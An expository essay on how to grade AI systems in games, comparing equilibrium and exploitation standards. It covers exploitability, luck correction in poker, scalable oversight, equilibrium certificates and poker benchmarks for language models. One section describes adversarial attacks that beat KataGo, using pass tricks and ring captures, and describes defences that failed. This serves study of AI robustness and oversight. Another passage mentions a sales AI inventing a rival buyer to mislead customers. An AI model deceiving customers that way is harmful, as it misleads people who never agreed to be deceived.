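# Equilibrium Play or Opponent Exploitation: How to Grade AI Systems in Strategic Domains

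## Games, equilibrium and what a judge is asked to grade

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Its founders studied parlour games, especially poker, and economists and engineers have since applied its methods to treaties, tax codes and network traffic. AI systems now face such decisions when they play poker, bargain over prices and defend computer networks against intruders who adapt to the defence. To train or evaluate such a system, a judge has to decide whether it acted well. The judge can be a person, a program or another AI model.

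If a poker program bets with a hopeless hand and its opponent folds, the program wins the pot, but a judge lacks most of the information needed to tell whether the bet was good. The opponent folded face down, so he may have given up a hand he should have kept. The judge saw only one response and does not know how often the same opponent would call such a bet. The judge also does not know why the program bet. It may have bluffed deliberately, or it may have wrongly estimated that it was ahead and won by luck. Unlike the correctness of an answer in arithmetic, the quality of a bet depends on how others respond, as does the quality of a low opening offer or a decision to leave one server lightly guarded.

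### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

Game theorists avoid part of this difficulty by grading a player's whole strategy instead of a single action. A *strategy* gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can face. In poker, a situation consists of what the player can see, which includes their own cards and all the bets so far but not the opponent's cards. In a *mixed strategy*, the player chooses at random among actions with set probabilities, such as betting a certain weak hand one time in four.

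The theory is strongest in *two-player zero-sum games*, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two-player poker is the standard example. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided that players may use mixed strategies (Quanta Magazine, *Why Winning in Rock-Paper-Scissors (and in Life) Isn’t Everything*, 2018).

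In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy also carries a guarantee. Write u(σ, τ) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the central identity:

max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ) = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ) = v*

On the left, the player commits to a strategy and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player who chooses the right mixed strategy loses nothing on average by letting the opponent know it in advance. Their common value v* is the *game value*, the expected payoff the player can guarantee (for the opponent it is −v*). *Student of Games* (2021) describes equilibrium play in such games as perfect defence, meaning that its average payoff does not fall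 below the game value against any opponent. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) adds that if such a game has several equilibria, a player's strategy from one and the opponent's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. A judge can therefore call one player's strategy an equilibrium strategy without asking which equilibrium the opponent's strategy comes from. Neither the guarantee nor this property holds in general for games with more than two players or with players whose interests partly coincide.

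Two more definitions complete the set. A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. *Exploitability* is how far below the game value a strategy can sink when the opponent plays a best response to it:

exploitability(σ) = v* − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly when σ is an equilibrium strategy. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, express it as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value. Papers that deal with a pair of strategies often report the average over both seats, so published numbers may not be directly comparable.

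### Rock-paper-scissors against a flawed opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each move one third of the time. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an example Quanta Magazine also uses.

Uniform play averages 0 a round here, as it does against every opponent. Always playing paper beats rock half the time, loses to scissors a quarter of the time and ties otherwise, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. No strategy does better, so paper is the best response. But an opponent who notices and switches to scissors wins every round, and the paper player's average falls to −1. Quanta Magazine proposes a milder counter that plays rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. It averages only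 1/16 of a point a round, but an adapting opponent can push that average no lower than −1/4.

| Strategy | Average against this opponent | Average against its worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock ¼, paper ½, scissors ¼ | +0.0625 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 | 1 |

The milder counter is equivalent to playing uniformly three quarters of the time and always-paper the remaining quarter, so it has a quarter of always-paper's gain and a quarter of its exposure. I think most readers will find the tied rows more interesting. A judge who looks only at exploitability gives always-paper and always-scissors the same bad mark, although always-paper wins against this opponent and always-scissors loses. Uniform play and always-rock get the same mark if the judge looks only at earnings,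 although nobody can beat uniform play and anyone who notices the pattern can beat always-rock.

### One bluff, three grades

Poker shows the same thing in a single action. The pot holds 100. A player with a hand that cannot win if the opponent calls bets another 100. If the opponent folds, the bettor collects the 100 in the pot, and if the opponent calls, the bettor loses the 100 just bet. With f for the proportion of the time that the opponent folds, the expected value of the bluff is

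100f − 100(1 − f)

compared with 0 for giving up the hand. At f = 0.6 the bluff earns 20 on average. At f = 0.5 it earns nothing, and at f = 0.4 it loses 20. The cards, the pot and the bet are identical in the three cases, and so is everything else the bettor can see at that moment. The same action deserves to count as good, indifferent or bad depending on a number that describes somebody else. Getting that number takes an *opponent model*, an estimate of how a particular opponent acts in each situation.

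Equilibrium analysis determines f differently. In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a general version of this situation, which they call Basic Endgame. Both players ante. One then gets a hand that is a sure winner with probability P and a sure loser otherwise, and only that player knows which. That player may bet or check (decline to bet), and the opponent may call a bet or fold. The Fergusons' solution uses what they call the indifference principle: if an optimal opponent would mix between two actions, a player should play so that the opponent does equally well with either.

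At equilibrium, the opponent must fold just often enough that bluffing and giving up earn the bettor the same amount, and the formula above gives f = 0.5. The bettor must bluff just often enough that calling and folding earn the opponent the same amount. A caller risks 100 to win 200, the original pot plus the bet. If a share q of the bets are bluffs, calling earns 200q − 100(1 − q) on average, which is zero at q = 1/3. One third of such bets are therefore bluffs, as long as P is below 2/3. Above that point, the bettor holds a winner so often that the opponent should always fold and the bettor should always bet.

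A full example makes the exploitability visible. Let each player ante 50 and let P be one half. The equilibrium bettor bets every winning hand and bluffs with half of the losing ones. From the payoffs that Ferguson and Ferguson give, the bettor's average winnings per hand, after subtracting his own ante, are these:

| Bettor's strategy | Opponent folds 60% | Folds 50% | Folds 40% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
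| Never bluffs | 20 | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Bluffs with half the losing hands | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Always bluffs | 30 | 25 | 20 | 0 |

The game value is 25. Never bluffing and always bluffing both have an exploitability of 25, because an opponent who knows the bettor never bluffs will fold every time, and one who knows he always bluffs will call every time. As the middle row shows, an equilibrium bettor earns 25 against both the timid and the stubborn opponent, so he gains nothing from either one's mistakes.

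A judge who grades by equilibrium can conclude very little from the single bluff at the start. With a losing hand, the equilibrium strategy bets half the time and checks half the time, so either action is consistent with it. The judge can object only to the frequency over many hands. But some single actions do fail. Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy, in *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, define a mistake as a choice that earns strictly less than the game value against some equilibrium strategy of the opponent. In one of their models, each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Facing a pot-sized bet, a player errs by calling with a hand below 1/12 or folding one above 5/6. For the three quarters of hands in between, neither calling nor folding is a mistake in this sense, although the equilibrium strategy they derive calls with the upper half of all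 hands.

The share of one third appears in several of Ferguson and Ferguson's models, including one in which the opponent may raise. The opponent's calling frequency varies more, from one half in Basic Endgame to 4/9 in John von Neumann's classic model, where even a poor hand has some chance of winning without a bet. Real poker departs further from the formulas. Ferguson and Ferguson remark that P depends on everything that happened in the earlier betting rounds, and that it would be remarkable if both players arrived at the same figure for it. The opponent can also infer something about the bettor's hand from their own cards, and players give away information through mannerisms they are unaware of. A judge who marks down a real bettor for bluffing 40% of the time has assumed a model of the game in which one third is correct, so equilibrium grading requires knowledge of the game even though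 it requires none of the opponent.

### The two standards

Under the *equilibrium standard*, the judge grades a strategy by its distance from equilibrium, whoever the opponent is. In a two-player zero-sum game, that distance is the strategy's exploitability, and lower is better. Under the *exploitation standard*, the judge grades a strategy by its payoff against the opponents it actually faces. Against an opponent playing τ, the grade is u(σ, τ) − v*, the gain over the game value, and higher is better. With several opponents, the judge averages the grades, weighting each opponent by how often the system meets it.

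A short inequality ties the two together:

−exploitability(σ) ≤ u(σ, τ) − v* ≤ exploitability(τ)

The left half holds because no opponent can do more damage than a best response, and the right half because no player can take more from an opponent than a best response does. Li and Huang call the upper limit the best-response gain and describe it as the most an equilibrium player can forfeit against a fixed opponent. It is 0.25 in the rock-paper-scissors example. So the choice of standard matters in proportion to how badly the opponents play. Opponents near equilibrium leave almost nothing to exploit, so a judge who rewards gains will find little to reward.

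Equilibrium play can forfeit a lot against bad players. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a program to adapt to its opponents in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck that researchers use because a computer can solve it exactly. Their most reckless test opponent raised far too often and had an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet used as poker's unit of account). An equilibrium strategy won about 0.02 big blinds a hand from this opponent, while the adaptive program won 0.84. But the program did worse than equilibrium play against several of the milder opponents, and Caen and colleagues warn that a best response to a wrong opponent model can itself be highly exploitable.

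Equilibrium players can profit from an opponent's errors. The flat row in the bluffing table and the uniform player's permanent zero come from very simple games, in which a flawed opponent still uses only actions that an equilibrium opponent might also use. In larger games, people make mistakes in the Fergusons' sense, such as calling with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff, and *Student of Games* notes that an equilibrium strategy can then win. The equilibrium player gains from these mistakes but does not adjust its strategy to exploit them further.

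The equilibrium standard also has a drawback, because exploitability measures only a player's worst case and can miss nearly everything else about how it plays. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable and get the same grade. Anyone choosing between them would want to know how hard the clever line is to find, which exploitability does not measure.

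### Winning, playing well and acting rightly

The result of a single poker hand is no guide to how well it was played, because even a terrible bluff wins if the opponent folds. Even tens of thousands of hands may not be enough to grade a player by results alone. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a margin that professionals regard as huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

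Their remedy, the AIVAT method of the title, corrects the score for luck. It estimates how good each position is for each player, then subtracts the gain from a favourable card. It also subtracts the gain when a player whose strategy is known happens to draw a lucky action from his own mixed strategy. The corrections average out to zero, so the adjusted score is right on average. In no-limit poker, the method can cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *PokerSkill* (2026), which evaluates language models at poker, reports that the implementation it uses cuts variance by a factor of about thirty. Its 5,000-hand tests are then about as precise as 150,000 ordinary hands, which would have cost between $10,500 and $45,000 per model configuration.

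Correcting for luck can reverse the verdict. Kim and Sandholm (2026) recall in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus, a six-player poker program, finished one of its experiments against human professionals with a net loss, but the luck-adjusted analysis showed superhuman play. They also show how a judge could abuse the method. By choosing the position estimates after seeing the Pluribus hands, they produced adjusted scores in which every player at the table won more than 2 big blinds a hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game, so the judge has to fix the estimates before looking at the data.

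Even a perfectly adjusted score only estimates u(σ, τ) for the opponents actually faced, so it belongs to the exploitation standard and can't replace exploitability. Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium strategy for Leduc hold'em against a learning program they had no reason to think strong, and it won 0.72 a game. A best response to the same program would have won about 2.39 a game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than a best response would win against a player who acts at random. The match result alone would have led readers to underestimate how weak the program was.

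Neither standard measures whether a strategy is ethical. Both take the payoffs as given and measure how well a strategy collects them or protects them under attack. Bluffing in poker wrongs nobody, because every player has accepted that bets may mislead. A sales system that invents a rival buyer makes a similar move, but the customer has not agreed to be misled. An equilibrium strategy for that negotiation might well tell the lie some of the time, and a judge who rewards gains against a credulous customer would favour telling it more often. A judge who cares whether the lie is permissible has to include that in the payoffs, forbid the lie, or grade it separately.

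### Judges who play worse than the system

All of this matters more because judges increasingly cannot recognize good play when they see it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems that are more able than their judges. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes it as using AI to help humans evaluate what AI does, and argues that it could work because evaluating is easier than generating. For example, someone who could not have found a bug in a large program can often confirm it once an assistant has pointed to the line. The difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and checking one is called the *generator–verifier gap*, and where it is wide, a weak judge can supervise a strong system.

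Leike offers games as evidence that the gap is common, since spectators can tell who is playing well without being able to play well themselves. He says chess is really easy to judge because the judge need only look at who won. That works for chess, where both players see the whole board and no cards are dealt, but much less well for a game in which 80,000 hands barely establish who is better. A negotiation may have no agreed winner at all. Leike himself doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good, and economic policy is also strategic, because people react to it. For bluffing and bargaining, the size of the gap depends on the grading standard. Under the exploitation standard, the judge has to find out how the opponents play, which may be as hard as the task given to the system. The equilibrium standard doesn't require that knowledge, but the judge needs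 the rules of the game, the system's full strategy and enough computing power to search for the reply that hurts it most.

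## How a judge can check a strategy against equilibrium

The equilibrium standard helps a weak judge only if checking a strategy is easier than producing one. Alignment researchers disagree about whether checking is easier in general, and both sides cite games as evidence.

### The dispute over verification

Leike states the optimistic view briefly in his talk and argues it at length in the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He begins with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, which would make their solutions easier to check than to find. Leike thinks checking is also easier in the games he mentions in the talk, and for most jobs and consumer products. He also cites academic reviewing, where a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS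 takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Review committees still agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) makes a similar point about training. No human player can tell the Go program AlphaZero which move to make next, but it still reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, because a computer can easily tell who has won a finished game.

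Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking seems easier than generating because people look at problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Anyone can write such a program, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Some commenters on the post disagreed. One said a judge can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, and another said the judge can demand a proof along with the program. The reply to the first was that the difficulty lies in "all possible inputs", because a checker has to work on whatever it receives and an adversary may be searching for the case that fools it. Reviewers seem good at their job partly because nobody expects them to catch every error. The defender of checking conceded that it is very hard to tell whether software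 has a security hole, but said people can usually confirm one once someone shows it to them. Another commenter objected that a judge who fixes holes one at a time never learns that none are left.

Somebody in the thread suggested that both camps are right about different things. Doing something for every input is harder than doing it for one, and finding a telling example is harder than confirming it. I find this the most useful remark in the exchange because the two claims can be clearly separated in games.

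### Who won, and who can be beaten

Anyone who can count the score can check who won a game of Go, and training by self-play needs little more than that. But the result concerns one game against one opponent. Under the equilibrium standard, the judge wants to know whether, for every opponent strategy τ,

u(σ, τ) ≥ v* − ε

for some small number ε. In other words, the exploitability of σ must be at most ε. A single opponent who does more damage than that refutes the claim, and the judge can confirm the refutation by letting the two play enough games. No list of opponents who tried and failed will prove it, because even rock-paper-scissors has infinitely many mixed strategies.

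Programs with similar results can differ a lot in how well they play against an opponent that has learned to exploit them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched in ordinary play ended up 28 points apart against such an opponent.

### Computing the best response

In a game of moderate size, the judge can replace the infinitely many opponents with one, the best response to σ. Once the judge fixes σ, the system no longer adapts, and each of its actions has a known probability. The opponent then only has to choose the actions with the highest expected payoff.

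To check the bettor who always bluffs in the earlier bluffing game, the judge first writes the strategy down in full, which here means "bet with every hand". Such a bet reveals nothing about the bettor's hand, so an opponent who calls wins 200 or loses 100 with equal probability. Calling therefore gains 50 more on average than folding and is the best response. Against a caller, the system wins 150 with its good hands (the opponent's ante and the call) and loses 150 with its bad ones, for an average of 0. Subtracting this from the game value of 25 gives the exploitability of 25 reported earlier.

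For a game with several rounds, the judge lays out a *game tree*, a diagram of every possible sequence of moves and chance events, and works backwards from the final decisions. At each of the opponent's decisions, the judge weights every hand the system might hold by the probability that σ would have reached this point with it. The judge must also choose the same reply in all the positions that the opponent cannot tell apart. Letting the reply depend on the system's hidden cards would overstate how much the opponent could win. If the players never forget what they have seen, one pass through the tree is enough.

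The subtraction at the end requires the game value, which the judge may not know in an unfamiliar game. In that case, the judge can ask the system for a strategy for each seat. Suppose the system gives a bettor's strategy that bluffs with half the losing hands and an opponent's strategy that folds 60% of the time. A best-responding opponent can hold the bettor's strategy to 25, and a best-responding bettor can earn 30 against the opponent's strategy by always bluffing. The game value must lie between 25 and 30, so the judge knows, without solving the game, that the bettor's strategy guarantees an amount at most 5 below the game value. If the opponent's strategy folded half the time instead, both figures would be 25, which would prove that both strategies are equilibrium strategies.

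In a two-player zero-sum game, a good strategy for the other player can serve as the proof that the commenter wanted along with the program. A judge can check the two strategies together even if they could never have found either one.

### What it takes to find an equilibrium

For two-player zero-sum games, the textbook method is *linear programming*, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to constraints that contain only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. In rock-paper-scissors the unknowns are the probabilities r, p and s of playing rock, paper and scissors, together with a guaranteed payoff v. The player's average is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. The task is to make v as large as possible subject to

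p − s ≥ v,  s − r ≥ v,  r − p ≥ v,  r + p + s = 1

with no probability below zero. The three averages add up to 0, so v cannot be positive. Setting v = 0 forces p ≥ s ≥ r ≥ p, which means that all three probabilities equal one third. Games with several rounds lead to larger problems of the same form, whose size grows in proportion to the game tree.

Computers can solve linear programs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking a strategy also takes polynomial time, so the belief that P ≠ NP, which Leike cites, does not explain why checking a strategy should be easier than finding one in zero-sum games. Any advantage the judge has must come from checking taking less work than finding, even though both take polynomial time.

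When one player's gain is not the other's loss, guarding against the worst reply is no longer the right aim, because the opponent has no particular wish to do harm. Each player's best choice depends on the other's probabilities, which are also unknown. If we knew which actions each player uses at equilibrium, we could find the probabilities with linear programming. But with 20 actions each, there are about a trillion combinations of these actions to try.

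A judge can easily check a proposed equilibrium of a two-player game by computing each player's best response to the other's strategy and seeing whether it earns more than the proposed strategy. Finding an equilibrium may be much harder. In 2006, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that this problem is *PPAD-complete* for general two-player games, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but it may be hard to find. The standard illustration is a huge network in which every point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. A path that starts at a point with an arrow out and none in must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

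Checking an equilibrium is easier than finding one, and as far as anyone knows, the difference is greatest in general two-player games. This helps a judge only a little, because an equilibrium strategy in such a game doesn't protect its player against an opponent who plays something else.

### How large the gap is in practice

Li and Huang measured how long it takes to check a strategy and to solve the game, using three small zero-sum games and a single processor thread. The check is one exact best-response computation over the whole game tree. To solve the game, they ran a standard solver for 400 rounds. In each round, the solver goes through the game, records how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better.

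| Game | Check | Solve | Solve time divided by check time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 3.07 ms | 6.62 s | about 2,160 |
| Leduc hold'em with five card ranks | 12.27 ms | 34.81 s | about 2,840 |
| Liar's Dice, one three-sided die each | 22.25 ms | 3.87 s | about 170 |

The solver is slower than the check mainly because it has to repeat its round hundreds of times, whereas the check needs one pass. Dividing the solve times by 400 gives about 17 ms per round in Leduc hold'em, roughly five times as long as a check. In Liar's Dice, a round takes less than half as long as a check. A more precise solution would need more rounds, which would increase the ratio of solve time to check time.

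These solves compute a counter-strategy to an opponent who follows a given model part of the time, which Li and Huang need for their method of limited exploitation. The timings do not directly measure equilibrium finding, but they are probably a fair guide to it because the solver differs from the ordinary equilibrium version in only two lines. The subtraction relies on a game value that the same kind of solver approximated beforehand, so Li and Huang add the possible error in that value to the bound. All three games are tiny, with 288 distinct decision situations in Leduc hold'em and 780 in the five-rank version.

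### Certificates that cover part of a game

Even one pass through the game tree is impractical if the tree is enormous or if nobody has written down the rules. In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) consider war games and financial simulations whose rules a program can discover only by playing. They propose a certificate made of a partial game tree and a strategy for each player. Where the partial tree ends, the certificate gives lower and upper bounds on what a player could earn from that point on.

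In a zero-sum game, the judge computes a floor and a ceiling from the partial game tree. The floor is the payoff the first player's strategy gets against a best response, with every unexplored branch counted at its lower bound. The ceiling is the highest payoff any strategy could get against the second player's strategy, with every unexplored branch counted at its upper bound. The exploitabilities of the two strategies add up to at most the ceiling minus the floor. The work is proportional to the size of the partial tree, however large the rest of the game is. The guarantee holds whatever the players do in the unexplored part.

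A small example shows how a judge can find a game's value without examining most of its moves. Suppose White can move to A or B, and a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. After A, Black has two replies, one leading to a draw and the other to a White win. After B, Black has a thousand replies, one of which wins at once. White can guarantee at least 0 by choosing A. Black can hold White to at most 0 by taking the draw after A and the win after B. The floor and ceiling are both 0, so the judge knows that the game is a draw without looking at the other 999 replies to B.

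A proof that White's strategy is safe needs only one White move in each position but every Black reply. A proof for Black works the same way with the roles reversed. If every position offers b moves and every game lasts d moves, there are N = b^d possible endings, and each player's proof covers about b^(d/2), or √N, of them. With ten moves per position and twelve moves per game, there are a trillion endings, and the two proofs together cover about two million. Zhang and Sandholm state this result for games without chance or hidden information, in which the players alternate and every branch has the same shape. They also assume a search that always looks at the best moves first. Such a search would require already knowing how to play, so the small proof is much easier to check than to find.

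When a game has hidden information, even the smallest certificate can be nearly as large as the whole game tree. Zhang and Sandholm show this with repeated matching pennies. In each round, two players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Only the second player learns what the other chose after each round. Over T rounds the tree has 2^(2T) endings, which is just over a trillion for 20 rounds. They prove that any certificate with a small error ε must contain at least on the order of N^(1−O(ε)) nodes, where N is the number of nodes in the whole tree, so the bound approaches N as ε shrinks. Roughly speaking, a player whose past choices are visible has to stay unpredictable in every round, so nearly every sequence of heads and tails must remain possible.

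But the equilibrium strategy for that player is to toss a fair coin each round. The argument for it, that no opponent can predict a fair coin, is easy to see and takes one sentence. The theorem rules out only short proofs that are partial trees, so a judge who understands the game might still find a shorter argument of another kind.

Zhang and Sandholm also prove that finding the smallest certificate, even approximately, is NP-hard. In their experiments, however, they often found very small certificates in large games and even in infinite ones. The judge still has to trust the payoff bounds. If the game involves chance and the judge can only estimate the odds by sampling, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

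### Looking for an exploit when the exact check is impossible

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to compute an exact best response to a Go program. So judges of such systems have to search for an opponent that does well against the program. Any opponent they find gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling (2017) devised a search of this kind for poker, called *local best response*, that needs little computation. The attacker has access to the strategy under test, so after each action it can update the probability of each hand its opponent might hold. It then picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming both players only check or call for the rest of the hand. Because it looks only one action ahead, it can miss a plan that needs two bets in sequence, but any amount it wins on average reflects a real weakness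 in the strategy. The method relies on poker-specific knowledge, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that such methods do not carry over to Go.

Timbers and colleagues instead use a learning program. It trains much as AlphaZero does, except that its search predicts the opponent's moves with the opponent's own network. Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that played without search. It still won 65% when the copy searched 800 positions a move, which Wang and colleagues put at the level of a top-200 professional or better.

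### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It learned by playing against itself, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, so there was some reason to hope it would be hard to exploit. Wang and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query its network for its response to any position but could not read the network's weights.

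Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Because this result might reflect only a quirk of the rules, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new attacker. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 95.7% of games against the patched program searching 4,096 positions a move, a level at which they estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched program, it won 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions a move.

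Both attackers play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts have learned the ring attack and can use it unaided to beat several superhuman programs.

If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an attacker that beats KataGo in 97% of games, playing each colour equally often, earns 0.94 a game. The game value averages 0 over the two colours, so KataGo's average exploitability is at least about 0.94 out of a possible 1. That is almost the same grade as the chess program that always resigns.

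Some weakness in KataGo was to be expected, since perfect play in Go is out of reach, but people were surprised by how little compute it took to find the exploit and how simple it is. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three ways of removing the weakness, and all three failed against newly trained attackers.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began the simplest defence, adding hand-made positions from the ring attack to the training games. The original attacker stopped winning, but a retrained version won 65% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, which searched 4,096 positions a move. Another attacker used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, to win 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move. After the developer added both attacks to the training data, Tseng and colleagues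 trained another ring attacker that won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even when the network searched 65,536 positions a move.

For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. Each defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. The final attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender when the defender searched 65,536 positions a move, although the attacker had used only 26% as much computation. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's design was at fault. That program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions that would expose the mistake.

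### Why a failed attack proves little

The nine-round experiment also shows how a judge could be fooled. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the final defender from a different starting point. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but at 4,096 its win rate stalled at 4% after more than 1,400 days of GPU time. A judge who had run only this attack would have concluded that the defender was nearly safe at that setting and probably safer with more search. But another attacker won 42% of games against the same defender at 65,536 positions a move.

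The final attacker beat three intermediate defenders that had also looked robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. Tseng and colleagues think those earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that the three defenders were no stronger than the last one. The 28-point difference in Legends of Code and Magic comes from one attack run per defence, so some of it may also reflect how well each attacker happened to learn.

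An attack may fail because the strategy is hard to exploit or because the attacker is weak, and the judge cannot easily tell which. Computing an exact best response avoids this problem because it always finds the strongest attack. In Go, the judge can confirm any weakness that somebody finds but can never confirm that none remain.

A judge in this position can at least record how hard a strategy is to exploit, which exploitability doesn't measure. Tseng and colleagues measure how much computation it takes to train a winning attacker, whether the defender can protect itself by searching more, and whether the defender makes losing blunders that a human would avoid. These measures are still one-sided, because an attack nobody has tried may need less computation. The defences did help by these measures, since attacks on the defended programs took more computation and worked less well when the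 defender searched deeply.

### Limit hold'em, where the exact check was possible

In limit Texas hold'em poker, the rules fix the size of every bet, which keeps the two-player game small enough for a computer to cover in full. Bowling and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015) that they had computed a strategy whose exploitability is below one thousandth of a big blind per hand. They call the game "essentially" solved because some error remains, but it is so small that a lifetime of play would not reliably reveal it, even to an opponent who knew the strategy and played a best response.

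A judge can learn much more from such a result than from KataGo's record. The figure for limit hold'em is an upper bound on how much any opponent can win on average, including opponents nobody has thought of, whereas KataGo's victories over professionals put no bound on its losses.

No-limit hold'em, the game poker players prefer, is too large for a judge to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. Players choose their own bet sizes, which makes the game tree vastly larger than it would be with fixed bets. Libratus and Pluribus reached superhuman strength in no-limit hold'em by first solving a simplified version, but Zhang and Sandholm point out that this approach gives no guarantee about how exploitable a strategy is in the full game.

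## Scoring and training language models by equilibrium play

Researchers use equilibrium play to grade language models at no-limit hold'em, even though the game is too large for an exact exploitability check. They can compare each of the model's actions with those of a solver, a program that computes an approximate equilibrium from a game's rules. They can also have the model play against a near-equilibrium program and count the winnings, or try to measure the model's exploitability. These methods can give the same player very different grades, because some departures from equilibrium lose money even against an equilibrium opponent, while others lose money only against an opponent who notices them.

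### Expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An *expected-value mistake* is an action that the equilibrium strategy never uses and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is using an action from the equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely.

In the earlier bluffing game, each player antes 50 and the equilibrium opponent folds to half of all bets. A bettor who checks a winning hand makes an expected-value mistake, because betting it would earn 100 on average and checking earns only 50. A bettor who bluffs with every losing hand, instead of half of them, makes a frequency mistake. The extra bluffs don't change the bettor's average result against this opponent, because bluffing and giving up both lose 50 on average.

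A single bluff can't show that a bettor bluffs too often, so the judge has to count bluffs over many hands. If a bettor bluffs with 60% of losing hands, a judge who can see the cards needs about 100 losing hands to clearly distinguish the excess from chance. In real poker the same situation rarely comes up twice, so the judge might never collect enough cases from a human player. But the judge can give a language model the same position 100 times and record how often it bets.

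Provost and colleagues illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Every move has an expected value of 0 against the equilibrium strategy, which picks each move with equal probability. No move can therefore be an expected-value mistake, and a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average, however long the match.

### Comparing each action with a solver's

PokerBench tests models action by action on 11,000 poker decisions with solver answers. Provost and colleagues object that the situations are hand-picked and do not cover everything a player can face.

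Scoring is also awkward when the solver randomizes between actions. Suppose the solver bets 60% of the time in some position and checks otherwise, and the judge awards a point whenever the model's action matches one drawn from the solver's strategy. A model that correctly bets 60% of the time matches in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model that always bets matches in 60% of cases, so it gets a higher score for betting too often.

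The judge could instead deduct the expected value that the action loses compared with the best available action. It would then correctly deduct nothing for either betting or checking, but it would again detect only expected-value mistakes. The judge has to compare the model's probabilities with the solver's to catch frequency mistakes.

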